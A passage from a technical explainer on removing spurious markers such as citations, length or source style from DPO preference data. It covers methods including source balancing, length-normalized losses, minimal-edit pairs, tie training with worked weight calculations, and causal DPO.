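| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The larger pool helped three of the four models, but it always did worse than judged data. The gains may not come from diversity alone, because the tiers also changed which models supplied the answers and how far apart they were in quality. Scores rose most on IFEval, one of the three tests used to rank the models. For Qwen 1.5 4B, the IFEval score rose by 9.1 points while mathematics and coding scores mostly fell. The smaller pool is a somewhat cleaner test because it mostly reused the models from the fixed pairs, and its advantage over those pairs was at most 0.4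 points.

Pooling can't remove a style that the better sources share. Two of the three models in the top tier were Gemma models. If 90% of their answers had some habit, compared with 10% of all other answers, the habit would predict the label 66% of the time in the nine-model dataset. That is much lower than the 90% in a fixed pair, but still higher than the 60% for correctness in the tool example.

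The proposition also covers only one marker at a time. Under the tier rule, a model that recognized all nine writing styles could still predict every label, since the higher tier is always preferred. Nine styles are harder to learn than two, but a simple classifier can tell seven apart in the emotion dataset.

### Using one source or one style

Taking both answers from the same source removes source markers, as in the self-generated pairs that worked best for Wang and colleagues' safety training. A check or a judge then has to decide which answer is preferred.

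For the tool example, the developer could sample two unaided answers to each question and use the search tool to check them. If each answer is independently correct 60% of the time, one is right and the other wrong in 48% of pairs. That is slightly more than the 44% of the original pairs that differ in correctness, and every label would be right. In practice, fewer pairs would differ because the model would get many questions right both times or wrong both times. Using the tool to check the answers instead of writing them also keeps out facts that the model didn't know. The drawbacks are the extra work of checking and any biases the checker has.

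If the developer already has a mixed dataset, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing it so that each source wins equally often against the other. From every 100 tool pairs, the developer would keep the 12 in which only the unaided answer is correct and 12 of the 32 in which only the tool-assisted answer is correct. Citations would then predict the label only 50% of the time. But the developer would have to judge all 100 pairs to find these 24.

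Yang and colleagues also tried to train a judge whose score for content was uncorrelated with length and source, but its accuracy fell to about chance. They warn that the method may have removed real signs of quality that happened to vary with style.

Another option is to have one model rewrite both answers in the same format. This may remove habits that nobody has listed, but it can also damage the property the pairs are meant to teach. If the rewriter corrected half the errors on both sides, tool-assisted answers would go from 80% to 90% correct and unaided ones from 60% to 80%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 10, and by the earlier rule of thumb, the developer would need four times as many pairs. A rewriter could also add errors or remove admissions of doubt. The developer therefore needs to rerun the style classifier and judge a sample again, using the rewritten pairs.

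### Length-normalized losses

Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token answer gains 2 and a 400-token answer gains 8. The longer answer gets four times the implicit reward for the same change per token. A length-normalized loss uses the average instead:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta\log\rho(y)}{|y|}$$

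Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. The average is much smaller than the sum, so $\beta$ has to be larger. Curci and colleagues used 5 and 10. For a 500-token answer, a $\beta$ of 5 gives each token a weight of $5/500 = 0.01$.

This takes almost no extra work and needs no new data, but it only changes how length enters the reward. If the chosen answers are usually longer, the model can still learn the phrases and structures that make them long. It also doesn't correct for differences in citations, headings or tone. Curci and colleagues used this loss in all their experiments, and their size rule still barely helped.

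Some other corrections subtract a penalty for the difference in length, and others, such as SamPO, compare equal numbers of tokens from each answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that all of these correct for a single, known feature.

### Minimal edits

A pair contains fewer markers if one answer is an edited copy of the other. In CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the model being trained writes the rejected answer, and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the original answers and GPT-4 Turbo revised them.

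The paper measures the similarity of the two answers in each pair by their shared vocabulary and by the number of small edits that separate them. CLAIR's pairs were by far the most similar on both measures. Even so, the two answers shared only about 43% of their combined vocabulary, so these "minimal" revisions were often substantial.

CLAIR is still a source rule, because GPT-4 Turbo edited every chosen answer and no rejected one. Phrases that GPT-4 Turbo uses often could therefore become a marker of chosen answers. One way to prevent this would be to have GPT-4 Turbo also make good answers worse and use the results as rejected answers, so that its phrasing appears equally in chosen and rejected answers.

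In the tool example, an editor could use the search result to correct the wrong fact in an unaided answer and leave everything else alone. The pair would then differ in correctness but not in citations. But this wouldn't help the model judge facts it has no way of knowing. Training on very similar answers also risks the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

### Tie training

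A developer can also add pairs that teach the model to ignore a marker, rather than remove it from the existing pairs. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. A tie is a pair of answers that are equal in the intended property but differ in the marker, such as two correct answers, only one of which has citations. Each tie gets a random label, so the answer with citations is marked as preferred half the time. The DPO loss doesn't change.

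Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but they penalize any preference between the two answers. If the model gives one answer a margin of $m$ over the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss is lowest at $m=0$, where it equals 0.69. At a margin of 2, the loss would be 0.13 with one label and 2.13 with the other, for an average of 1.13. The wrong label raises the loss more than the right one lowers it, so training pushes the margin back to zero. Since the answers are equally correct, the model can reduce the margin only by giving less weight to citations, and it does so until that weight reaches zero.

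The ordinary pairs push the other way, so the final weights depend on the mixture. These are the exact optimal weights for the tool example, assuming that the model recognizes only correctness and citations:

| Ties in the training data | Weight on correctness | Weight on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 4.39 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.40 |

With 30% ties, the weight on citations falls by two thirds, but a wrong answer with citations still beats a correct one without them. Correctness outweighs citations only when ties make up well over half the data.

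The developer may not need to write any new answers, since 56% of the original tool pairs are already ties. Labeling these ties at random instead of by the rule would lower the weight on citations to 0.82 and leave the weight on correctness at 0.78. Yamamoto and Kawahara go further and reverse the labels of such pairs.

The theory of Moya and colleagues also shows that ties work better when their answers differ more in the marker. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the data. Let $\lambda_0$ be the average squared difference in the marker among those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same average among the ties. In the simplest case of their log-linear model, tie training multiplies the weight on the marker by at most

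$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

With 30% ties, this factor is 0.70 if the two averages are equal and 0.32 if the ties' average is five times as large.

### The hotel test

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the Llama model that had learned to choose hotels partly by irrelevant details such as lobby size. They paired hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most attractive irrelevant details and the other the least attractive, and picked the preferred hotel at random. In a weaker version, the slightly better hotel also had slightly more attractive irrelevant details. Ties made up 30% of the data in both versions.

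| Training | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With weak ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With strongly contrasting ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so extra training can't explain the difference in their effects. In a separate experiment with several random seeds, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points when 10% of the data were ties, about half the gain from 50% ties.

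The hotels were artificial, so Moya and colleagues could calculate their quality and knew which details were irrelevant. With natural answers, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, which a source rule was meant to avoid. The two answers' difference in quality only has to be small compared with their difference in the marker.

Training on ties also can't make the model less biased than the judge's ties. If a judge favours answers with citations, the pairs it rates as equal will tend to be pairs where the answer with citations is slightly worse. Training on them teaches the model to trade correctness for citations at the same rate as the judge. That could still be an improvement on a source rule.

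### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful for training than others. If a model already gives both answers the same implicit reward, training on the tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues train a model on the ordinary pairs, compute its margin $m$ (the difference in implicit reward between the two answers) on every tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model from the start on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows with the size of the margin.

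The experiments put the marker in the answers themselves, which makes them closer to a source rule than the first hotel test. In a new hotel task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct compared complete hotel profiles. In another task, the safe answer to a request was always the chosen one and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. The ties were copies of a preferred answer with only the marker changed. These are the accuracies when the correlation was reversed, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 500 ties:

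| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, the model trained without ties scored 30.5%, so it was following the irrelevant details more often than quality. Selection mattered less as the number of ties approached the full pool of 2,000. Using the full pool on the emoji task also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%, as expected when a model stops using a cue that still works on those pairs.

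Continuing to train the existing model with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on hotels with no correlation from 73% to 87%, but it also raised the average squared margin between answers that differed only in the marker from 27 to 33. Starting again instead reduced this average to 0.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly thought that continued training had made the model less sensitive to the marker.

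The method requires a known marker, a reliable way to change it without affecting quality, and two training runs. It could also go wrong if one answer in a supposed tie is better than the other. That difference in quality may give the pair a large margin, so selecting the largest margins could favour these mistaken ties. The experiments avoided this problem because the paired answers differed only in the marker.

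Moya and colleagues also discuss a kind of tie that is easier to make, from a method called RRM. It pairs two answers written for other prompts, so the developer doesn't need to know the marker. However, the two answers usually differ in content too, so training on them may also weaken the features that the developer wants the model to learn.

### Adjusting for a known confounder

A confounder is a factor that affects both the text and the label. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose averaging over its possible values. In one of their datasets, the confounder was whether annotators were looking for helpful or harmless answers. In the other, it was which of 18 Reddit communities had voted on the answers. Their method inserts a description $u$ of the context into the prompt and averages the DPO loss over several such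 descriptions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,u)}\right)\right]$$

On three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this raised reward accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on the Reddit data and by 1 to 3 points on the other dataset. The effect on the models' own answers was smaller. Their win rate against the datasets' preferred answers rose by up to 2.2 points in five of six comparisons and fell by 0.7 points in the sixth.

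The causal formula requires the label that each pair would have received in each context, but the method reuses each pair's one recorded label with every sampled description. It may therefore work more like data augmentation, which would also explain why sampling two, four or six communities made little difference. Computation grows with the number of descriptions, so using all 18 communities would take about 18 times as much. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment is incomplete if an important confounder is missing.

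Applying the causal formula to a source rule would remove too much, eliminating the effect of correctness along with that of citations. The confounder would be which of the two answers came from the tool, and this alone determines the label. Averaging over both possibilities with equal weight would give every pair a preference of 50%, whatever the answers contained.
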